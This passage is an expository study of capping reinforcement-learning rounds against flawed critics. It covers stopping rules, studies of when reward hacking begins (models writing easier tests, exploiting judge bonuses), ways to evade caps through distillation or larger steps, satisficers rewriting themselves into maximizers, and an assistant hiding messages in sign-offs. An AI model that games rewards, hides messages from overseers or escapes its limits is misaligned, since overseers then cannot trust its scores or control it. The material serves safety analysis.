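| Round | Slope | Angle from the proxy | Lowest true gain if $\theta = 15°$ | Lowest true gain if $\theta = 30°$ |
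|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 26° | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 53° | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 73° | 0.04 | −0.22 |

With $\theta$ at 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so the developer can run two rounds. With $\theta$ at 15°, the threshold is about 0.26 and all three rounds pass. The third round fails once $\theta$ exceeds 17.5°, and the second fails once $\theta$ exceeds 36.9°. The developer must measure the slopes before using the rule to convert a belief about the critic into a number of rounds.

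Slopes tend to fall because probabilities can't go below zero. At first, a policy that gives every action some chance can move straight in the proxy's direction. The shop's assistant might earn more stars by sending fewer rude replies. Once it sends none, any further gains have to come from other changes, such as more generous refunds. Each time the policy reaches a limit like this, its path bends further from the proxy's direction and is more likely to lead away from the true objective.

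If the slopes never rise, the rule picks the policy in the sequence with the best worst-case true reward, where the worst case covers every true reward of a given length within the angle $\theta$. If the slopes sometimes rise, the developer may stop too early, but the guarantee against over-optimization still holds. In the chain of messages leading to a service plan, the first four rounds don't change what happens to a customer who starts at message 1, so the movement to divide by is zero. The fifth round makes the whole change at once. The test applies to that round itself, so the harmlessness of the first four can't help it pass.

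### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, branching trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, but this never happened when they used the stopping rule.

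Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Losses were smallest in the random problems, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest on the cliffs. The rule makes the developer stop as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still be rising. In the roughly 80% of cases with no over-optimization to prevent, stopping early could not help.

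The guarantee fails if $\theta$ is set too low. A developer who believes the angle is at most 15° when it is really 30° would run the third round in the table, which could lower the true reward. In the worst case, the result is as bad as optimizing without any stopping rule. Setting $\theta$ too high is safe but loses more reward.

Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the angle because they had made both rewards. They suggest that other developers estimate it from how they trained the reward model and how much data they used, or by asking experts to judge the true reward directly. Rare disasters make the angle hard to estimate, as they do the correlation between the two rewards. If the critic gives a ruinous action an ordinary score, that action alone can make the two rewards nearly perpendicular, and a correct value of $\theta$ would then rule out almost every round.

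Calculating the occupancy measure is another obstacle. In a small grid, a computer can calculate it exactly. In larger environments, developers have to estimate it by running the policy many times, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. For an assistant that writes free text, almost every conversation is a new situation, so listing them all is impractical.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using a failed test to identify when more information about the true reward is needed. That information could reduce $\theta$ and make further rounds acceptable, so a developer doesn't have to end training when a test fails.

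### What image restoration requires

Mathematicians have studied a similar stopping problem in *inverse problems*, where the aim is to infer a cause from imperfect measurements of its effects. For example, an algorithm can sharpen a blurred, grainy photograph a little at a time. Early iterations recover real detail, but later ones increasingly turn the grain into false detail.

The standard stopping rule is the *discrepancy principle*. After each iteration, blur the current estimate again and compare it with the photograph. Stop as soon as the difference is no larger than the noise, since any closer match would be fitting the grain. Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025), in *EarlyStopping*, give the rule in this form:

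$$\text{stop at the first } m \text{ for which } \lVert Y - A f_m \rVert^2 \le \kappa, \qquad \kappa \approx n\sigma^2.$$

Here $Y$ is the photograph, $f_m$ is the estimate after $m$ iterations, $A$ is the blurring operation, $n$ is the number of pixels and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each pixel. In many settings, the expected misfit equals $n\sigma^2$, plus the error from detail not yet recovered, minus the error from fitted noise. When the misfit reaches $n\sigma^2$, the two errors are therefore about equal. Stopping exactly where they are equal gives a total expected error at most about twice the lowest achievable.

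One guarantee that Ziebell and colleagues describe requires the threshold $\kappa$ to be within roughly $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^2$ of $n\sigma^2$. For an image of 10,000 pixels, that means knowing the noise variance to within about 1%. Even with an accurate threshold, chance variation in the misfit can make the algorithm run too long if the best stopping point comes very early. No rule that decides during the run whether to stop can avoid this. The remedy is to run until the discrepancy principle is satisfied, then choose among the earlier iterations.

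In *ill-posed* problems, tiny changes in the measurements can correspond to large changes in the cause. The mathematician Bakushinskii proved that, for these problems, a stopping rule that uses only the data (here, the photograph) and not the noise level cannot guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth in the worst case as the noise shrinks to zero.

Becker (2010), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto*, sketches the proof. Suppose such a rule existed. Given a perfect photograph, which has no noise, it would have to return the exact image. Now take a series of perfect photographs of different scenes, each closer than the last to a photograph of some target scene. The rule returns the exact image for each one. But when the noise level is unknown, each photograph could also be a slightly noisy picture of the target, so the rule's answers must approach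 the target image too. Whenever photographs are close, then, the images behind them must also be close, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is ill-posed.

*Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) explains that this is why mathematicians call rules that ignore the noise level "heuristic". Such rules can still work very well in practice. Becker also shows that the theorem doesn't fully extend to random noise, where the answer depends on which probability distributions are possible.

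Another option is to repeat the measurement. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, average many independent measurements and estimate the noise from how much they vary. With this estimate, the discrepancy principle gives an answer that is very likely close to the truth once there are enough measurements. But the average squared error can still grow without limit as measurements are added. In their example with $n$ measurements, the probability of badly underestimating the noise may be as low as one in $10^n$, but the squared error when this happens is on the order of $100^n$.

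Harrach and colleagues add an "emergency stop" to protect against the rare cases where the stopping rule fails badly. It limits how far the algorithm can go, and the limit depends only on the number of measurements. For gradient descent, this is a cap on the number of iterations. The cap keeps the average squared error bounded, and under a mild extra condition the error shrinks to zero. The stopping rule usually ends the run before the cap is reached.

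These theorems concern linear measurement problems, so they apply to critics only by analogy. The critic's scores would correspond to the noisy photograph and the true objective to the sharp image. A developer would stop when the remaining gains were no larger than the critic's error. The developer would have to get the size of that error from a source other than the scores, as with $\theta$ in Karwowski and colleagues' rule. Repeated ratings could reveal the random part of the error. But Harrach and colleagues assume that the measurements are right on average, which isn't true of ratings from customers who reward false refunds.

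### When reward hacking begins

Two 2026 studies measured how many training steps pass before reward hacking appears. In both, the model writes new answers at each step, receives scores and adjusts slightly, so each step is a small soft round.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the critic a flaw. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions or answer health questions, and a larger model judged its answers. A second judge added a bonus whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, which let them see when the two scores separated. They dated the *onset* of hacking to the step where the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

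| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Phrases of blessing | None seen | – |
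| Health questions | A particular format | None seen | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad ones. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread, perhaps because training the model to give better answers also discouraged them. Changing the size of the bonus didn't alter this pattern. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were just six onsets. The onset dates are also approximate, and other reasonable thresholds put the onset for the format bonus as late as step 443.

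A cap of 100 steps would have been too late for two of these flaws and more than 350 steps too early for both cases of self-praise. The model, the training method and the size of the bonus were the same throughout. To choose the right cap, a developer would have needed to know which flaw the critic had, and could then have tried to fix that flaw.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking without access to the unbiased score. Its estimates were within 16 steps of the onset in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. However, the agent compares answers from early and late in training, so it partly relies on evidence that appears only after hacking has spread. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs.

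### Copying a cap from one training run to another

In the second study, *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined whether developers could predict the onset of hacking before training. They collected 325 training runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve coding problems whose tests had known loopholes. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own, easier test. In the others, it could memorize the answers to the examples in the question. They defined onset as the first step in which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

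How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict onset, because a model with a higher starting rate could take much longer to reach it than one with a lower rate. Onset also depended on the *training recipe*, meaning the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Runs with the same recipe also varied, so the researchers tried to predict a range of onset times for each recipe.

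For every problem, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. In each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts at random and adjusts the probabilities according to the attempts' rewards. Success on one problem can also change the probabilities on others, as it does in real training. The researchers estimated the strength of these effects from ten runs of the smaller model and simulated eight recipes for the larger one.

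For these eight recipes, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Running each recipe five times and using the median of those runs gave an average error of 23.5%. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both errors were exactly zero. This probably means hacking never became dominant in those runs, since Deng and colleagues assigned the final step to any run that didn't reach onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error was 12.9%.

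Three parts of the recipe changed the onset:

- **Attempts per problem.** Raising the number from 16 to as many as 64 could bring the onset forward. When hacks are rare at first, more attempts make it likelier that the model finds one and that training reinforces it.
- **Learning rate.** Changing it could also shift the onset considerably. If the explanation for the zero errors is right, a lower rate delayed hacking, as smaller steps should.
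- **Order of the problems.** Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. Four orders that they chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

The last result shows that a cap copied from one recipe to another may come too late. Suppose hacking becomes dominant at step 100 with an ordinary problem order and at step 197 with a better one. A developer who tests the better order might reasonably choose a cap of 150. If a colleague uses that cap with the same model, problems and learning rate but the ordinary order, training will continue for 50 steps after hacking has become dominant.

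Predictions could help a developer set a separate cap for each recipe, but the median onset would be a poor choice because hacking becomes dominant earlier in about half of all runs. At onset, half of the attempts are already hacks, so a safety cap should come well before even the earliest predicted onset. SimHack also needs example runs on the same problems and a detector that recognizes the hacks. It would have no data for predicting an onset if nobody had noticed the loophole.

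## Why developers run more rounds

Even a developer who has found a good place to stop may train past it to keep up with a rival. Suppose two firms sell reply-writing assistants to shops, and each chooses between three rounds of improvement and six. The extra rounds earn an assistant more stars, which most shops use to compare assistants. They also produce more false refund promises, and each scandal over these promises makes shops warier of both firms.

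The market is worth 10. Firms that choose the same number of rounds split it evenly. Otherwise, the firm running more rounds gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each firm that chooses six rounds reduces both firms' payoffs by 2 in expected harm. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B runs 3 rounds | B runs 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A runs 3 rounds | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A runs 6 rounds | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

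If developer B runs three rounds, developer A earns 6 by running six and 5 by running three. If B runs six, A earns 1 by running six and 0 by running three. Running six is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both run six and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 5 each by stopping at three.

The result depends on who pays for the harm. Going from three rounds to six wins a firm 3 of the market whatever its rival does, and costs it 2. It also costs the rival 2, but that doesn't affect the firm's choice. If a court made each firm pay for all the harm its own rounds caused, going to six would cost 4 and gain 3, so both would stop at three. But if the harm fell entirely on the shops' customers, both firms would run six and still earn 5 each, so they would have no financial reason even to want an agreement to stop.

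### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a starker case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team could lower $s$ by running more improvement rounds than is safe.

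A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival succeeds. The number $e$ measures the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the one case in $n$ where the team would have won anyway. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

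$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower safety. A larger $\mu$ raises it, because skill then matters more and skimping on precautions gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When $\mu$ is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

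| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1, which means it takes every precaution. If its lead is small, it takes almost none. Developers who publish their benchmark scores give each other this kind of information.

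Neither calculation measures the pressure on real companies. The race has a single winner, whereas the two firms share a market. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows how much risk it adds by cutting safety, but a developer with a flawed critic may add risk without knowing it.

### When buyers notice the damage

Competition can also favour stopping early. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the shops can tell that the six-round assistant is worse, and these shops split 8 to 2 in favour of the three-round one. The others still judge by stars. Running six rounds then wins a firm $3 - 6p$ of the market instead of 3, and the firm still bears 2 in harm. Six rounds are no longer worthwhile once more than a sixth of the shops notice. If the firms bore none of the harm, more than half the shops would have to notice.

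The pressure to run more rounds is dangerous mainly when the harm is hidden or falls on someone else. If extra rounds make a model worse at arithmetic, as happened in one of the self-training experiments, its buyers will soon find out. If they make it worse at medical questions while its maths scores hold steady, hospitals may stop using it even though schools keep it. False promises of refunds are harder to notice, because they please customers at first and the shop sees only the ratings. A buyer's trial would not reveal a disaster that happens once in a million replies.

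### How long training runs have become

Developers' papers on reinforcement learning usually count training steps. Each step is a small soft round, so one run contains thousands of them.

ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, trained a small model for about 2,000 steps, and the model came to rival larger ones on some benchmarks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) went several times further. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

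| Run | Model | Steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion parameters | about 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 8 billion parameters | 7,400 | 100,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Llama 4 Scout | 7,100 | about 50,000 |

Commercial developers have expanded this stage of training too. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on it for o3 as for o1. (An hour on a newer processor does more work, so these figures are only roughly comparable.)

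Khatri and colleagues started with a recipe that has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. They say this is consistent with other reports of large runs. Each update is measured from the recent version of the model that wrote the answers, so a longer run can move the model further from the demonstrator.

They describe the gains with a curve that flattens:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

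Here $R_C$ is the share of test problems solved after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B$ at 2, close to a value they fitted for their own recipe, twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 80% of the gain, four times yields 94%, and eight times yields 98.5%. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds less than 5% of the gain.

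The level at which performance flattens depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised this ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. When returns flatten, a developer in a race can change the recipe and keep training.

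Scores on different tests can also level off at different times. With small batches, scores on fresh problems of the kind used in training kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. A developer watching only the first set of scores would have seen a reason to continue.

Many developers never reach the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it typically appears late, beyond the budget of most runs with limited compute. The paper compares the flattening curve with a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same gain. Both fit the measured scores almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, so a developer partway through a run may be unable to tell from the scores whether a ceiling is near. On maths problems, both curves reliably predicted the results of up to twice as much compute, but predictions for coding and planning were less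 steady.

A developer who stops training early can miss further gains. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2, a non-profit research institute, produced Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, by making additional passes over the same reinforcement learning questions. Scores rose by at least 4 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 4 on logic puzzles, and by 4 and 20 on two tests of following instructions.

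Longer runs can also break down. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), continuing one run with unchanged settings caused a sharp drop in scores on competitive programming problems. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference policy jumped. The researchers responded with a "hard reset", which replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier updates, and training could then make progress again. A developer with a safety cap might have treated the breakdown as a reason to stop.

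### Keeping a cap in name only

That reset also moves the anchor, so the KL penalty can stay small while the total distance from the demonstrator grows.

A firm that has promised to run only three rounds can still optimize further within them. It can take larger steps, since a few large steps can move a policy as far as many small ones. It can also draw more samples in each round. If the scorer stays fixed, three rounds of best-of-4 selection amount to keeping the best of 64 drafts, while three rounds of best-of-64 selection amount to keeping the best of 262,144.

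A developer can also restart the count through *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Suppose a firm runs three rounds, distils the result into a new model, and calls that model its demonstrator. If the copy is perfect, the new model starts where the old one stopped, but its official count is zero. After three more rounds, it is where the original would have been after six. If both firms in the game do this, they each earn 1 while technically keeping their promises.

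A developer might distill a small model from a larger one without meaning to evade the cap, because distillation can make a small model good with little compute. *Olmo 3* suggests that the small Qwen 3 models do better on knowledge tests mainly because their developer distilled them from its largest model. A count of the small model's own rounds would leave out all of the large model's training.

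To close this gap, a cap would have to account for the earlier models whose outputs a model learned from. One rule would give a new model the highest round count among them. That would work for deliberate distillation within a company, but it would be much harder to apply to text from the web, some of which comes from other companies' models whose round counts are unknown.

### What an auditor could verify

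An auditor with full access to the training logs and saved versions of the model could count updates and check the step size. The auditor could then check the update count against the number of sampled answers. A run of 7,400 updates with 768 answers each, the standard batch in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, uses about 5.7 million answers. If the logs contain ten times as many, either the batches were larger or some updates are missing from the count.

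Measuring compute would catch some of what a count of updates misses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which examines the training of the Olmo 3 models, finds that generating answers takes more time and energy than updating the model. Drawing more samples per round therefore clearly increases compute use, but multiplying the step size by ten does not. Total machine use is also ambiguous, since a model generates answers for training in much the same way as it does for customers.

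A more direct check would be to estimate the KL divergence between the finished model and the original demonstrator from a sample of replies, instead of counting rounds. This would catch large steps, heavy sampling and moved anchors. But the auditor would need both models' probabilities, which a customer usually can't get, and proof that the firm had supplied the real demonstrator and not a distilled one. Even a small divergence would not rule out a large increase in the probability of a rare disaster.

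### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once promised to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out these levels and the safeguards each required.

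Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, the capability levels had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. An executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

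Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

In the two-firm game, a firm that promises three rounds unconditionally earns 0 if its rival runs six. A firm that promises three only on good evidence that its rival will do the same earns 5 or 1. Anthropic's policy now contains promises of this conditional kind for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or that help to double the pace of AI progress:

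- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay until it does.

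The first promise applies when one team is far ahead, which is when the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues is least dangerous. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where the pressure is greatest, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In the game, the argument against pausing alone is sound for a single firm, but every firm can make it, and if they all act on it, each gets a payoff of 1.

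Anthropic's policy doesn't limit the number of improvement rounds. The closest it came was a 2024 rule that called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. That rule limited how much training could happen between checks, but not the total. The current policy provides for a yearly outside review, but only of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic's public risk reports may leave out details of training methods, which a reader would need to count rounds. But the company plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work, and an auditor with access to those logs could count the rounds.

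### Proposed bans

A law could bind every firm at once. In the game, limiting both firms to three rounds would raise their payoffs from 1 to 5. A private agreement could do the same if each firm could check on the other, but competition law may make rivals wary of agreeing to hold back their products.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026, which has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who tried to get around it could face up to 20 years in prison.

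In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the September bill, points out that the bill uses the term once and never defines it. The bill does list six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and would outlaw any system with even one of them. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a separate bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

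These proposals depend on what a system can do, or on whether AI is doing the work of improving AI, so they can't be converted into a number of rounds. A customer-service assistant could go through a hundred rounds without gaining any ability to do AI research, while a single round might give a stronger model that ability. The definition of self-improvement would matter most for models that learn from their own solutions. Such a model writes its own training data and may also judge it, so a loosely worded ban could cover a few rounds of practice on school maths problems. The pause in the September bill comes closest to a cap on rounds, because developers of advanced systems could not run any while it lasted.

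## Whether a cap is a principled limit or an arbitrary one

A developer who promises to stop after three rounds may have to explain to a regulator or an impatient colleague why the number isn't two or four. A sceptic could argue that no good explanation exists:

1. Every round serves the same objective, which is a higher score from the critic.
2. Stopping early leaves that objective as it was.
3. Nothing in the method singles out a particular number of rounds.
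4. If a particular cap turns out to be safe, that is therefore an accident of the case.

The service-plan chain fits this argument well, since a cap of four rounds was safe only because the chain had five messages.

### Testing the argument

The objective can change between rounds when developers retrain the critic, as it did in the voucher example. But this does little to support a cap, because a better critic may make later rounds safer than earlier ones. And if every version of the critic learns from customers who reward false refunds, the scores may change from round to round but still have the same worst fault.

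The limit on departure from the clerk holds whatever the objective is, so it matters less than it seems that stopping early leaves the objective unchanged. Similarly, a speed limiter on a van makes crashes less deadly without changing where the driver wants to go.

The sceptic is right that policy improvement itself doesn't determine a cap, but a developer can derive one by stating how much risk is tolerable. In the earlier example, a tolerable risk of one in a thousand, with each round at most doubling a probability, gave a cap of nine. The sceptic can reply that somebody still had to choose the tolerable risk.

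Speed limits face the same objection. The choice of 30 miles an hour over 29 is a convention, but the range of acceptable limits is not, because 90 would be wrong for a street with a school on it. The cap formula also gives a range. If reasonable people put the tolerable risk anywhere between one in 2,000 and one in 500, the cap is between eight and ten rounds. None of them could use the formula to defend 20 rounds, because 20 doublings multiply the risk by more than a million, which leaves no guarantee.

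Regulators of other dangerous technologies also start from a stated risk. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give two American examples: the fatality rate of aircraft is limited to one in 100,000 per hour, and the frequency of core damage in nuclear reactors to one in 10,000 per year. Few people would call these limits arbitrary, even though both are round numbers.

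The comparison with speed limits fails in one respect, because a round can be tiny or enormous, while a mile an hour is the same in every vehicle. Without a limit on step size, a cap on rounds is more like limiting how many times a driver may press the accelerator but not how hard.

Whether a cap's safety is an accident therefore depends on where the number came from and which harm it concerns. If a developer stops at three rounds because the gains flatten there, the sceptic is right, since nothing connects the plateau with the harm. The nine-round cap is principled for one-in-a-million disasters, because nine doublings keep them below one in a thousand. But if the clerk also makes a false promise in 1% of replies, the cap is arbitrary for that fault, because seven doublings are enough to remove any limit on it.

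### Three meanings of "principled"

So far, "principled" has meant that the cap follows from a stated risk. It could instead mean that the cap still works after small changes in the set-up, or that it stays in place under pressure to relax it. A cap can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

The nine-round cap follows from a stated risk, but it is fragile because it depends on the training settings. If a change in those settings let each round triple a probability instead of doubling it, nine rounds could multiply the clerk's risk by 19,683, to about 2%, when the developer was aiming for 0.1%. The correct cap would then be six. A more robust approach would be to fix the total increase at a factor of 1,000 and recalculate the number of rounds whenever the settings change.

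A separate problem is that few safety measures are as easy to undo as a cap. The developer already has the model from the last permitted round, so running another takes no new research, and competition gives developers a reason to do it. A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post about AI systems guided by human approval, wrote more generally that if a developer makes an AI safer by limiting its intelligence, "someone will just copy your design and remove the limit."

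Drivers ignore speed limits too, but that is a reason to enforce the limits and doesn't make them arbitrary. Deriving a cap from a stated risk also helps when a colleague asks for a tenth round, because the colleague then has to argue that a higher risk is acceptable or that the clerk is safer than the developer assumed. If the number was only a habit, the colleague has no reasoning to dispute.

### Whether a capped process produces a mild agent

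A cap limits how hard the training process optimizes. A developer may hope that the resulting assistant will also hold back in its own work. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes this property. A mildly optimizing AI asked to paint one car pink paints the car and stops, rather than going to extremes to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

One attempt at mildness is the *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. Arbital explains that a threshold allows mild plans but doesn't exclude extreme ones. If a 95% chance of a pink car is good enough, a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, whatever else it involves. A plan in which the satisficer turns itself into a *maximizer*, an agent that always looks for the highest score, may pass too. Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent", because a satisficer can approve of its own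 way of thinking, but not "reflectively stable", because it can also approve of others.

In his 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach its threshold. A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, raising the expected prize to 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

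Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. One pointed out that an agent choosing its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong accepted this, but noted that such an agent would behave like a maximizer anyway.

These arguments concern satisficers and don't apply directly to caps. A satisficer uses its threshold to make decisions, whereas the developer, not the policy, sets a cap on training rounds. Training a policy for three rounds doesn't necessarily make it seek a fourth.

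But a capped process can still produce a policy that optimizes hard. If comparing many possible replies before writing one leads to better scores, even a single round may favour a network that has learned to do this. The cap limits the developer's rounds but not the comparisons the network makes for each customer. Arbital argues that any optimizing process that arises inside an AI should count towards its total optimization, but a count of training rounds leaves such processes out.

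The assistant may also build something that optimizes. If it can write software and the shop's owner asks it to raise the ratings, it could write a program that tries thousands of wordings on customers and keeps whichever gets the most stars. The program would go on improving after training had stopped, and writing it might take the assistant very little effort. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work.

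A cap that limits the density ratio gives the same protection against this as a quantilizer, but it depends on such programs being rare in the demonstrator's own work. If the demonstrator is a marketing specialist who writes one in every 20 tasks, five doublings raise the permitted frequency from 5% to above 100%, so the cap no longer limits how often they appear.

Mild optimization would not be enough in any case. Arbital notes that an AI could find a plan that takes little effort and still ends with whole galaxies turned into pink cars. It recommends combining mild optimization with a limit on side effects and a small, clearly achievable goal.

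### Justifying each round

A developer could allow as many rounds as an overseer can check, instead of fixing the number. In the approval-directed design mentioned at the beginning, an agent called Arthur takes the actions that a human called Hugh would rate most highly. Paul Christiano, who proposed the design, suggested letting Hugh consult Arthur before giving a rating. With Arthur's help and plenty of time, Hugh could oversee an agent slightly smarter than Arthur, which could then help Hugh oversee the next. Christiano called this *bootstrapping*, and expected it to continue until it reached the limits of the available technology.

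*Iterated amplification* turns this idea into a training procedure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, posting as William_S, 2019) describes a version based on imitation. A model learns to imitate experts who demonstrate how they break problems into smaller pieces and combine the results. In the *amplification* step, many copies of the model work together. In the *distillation* step, a new model learns to imitate the group. These two steps then repeat. At the shop, one copy could look up the customer's order, another could check the refund rules, and a third could look for promises the shop can't keep. The next assistant would learn to do all three jobs at once.

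According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more" to judge an action well enough. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer doesn't need to know which box it is if the AI can't tell, but if the AI knows and the overseer doesn't, the overseer can't reliably reward the right choice.

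An overseer may catch some long schemes early. In the AXRP interview, Lindner argued that the first actions in a plan to tamper with the reward often look very strange for the task, so a person would not approve them. But the steps of other schemes can look normal, as each "Best wishes" did in the earlier example of an assistant that hid a message in its sign-offs.

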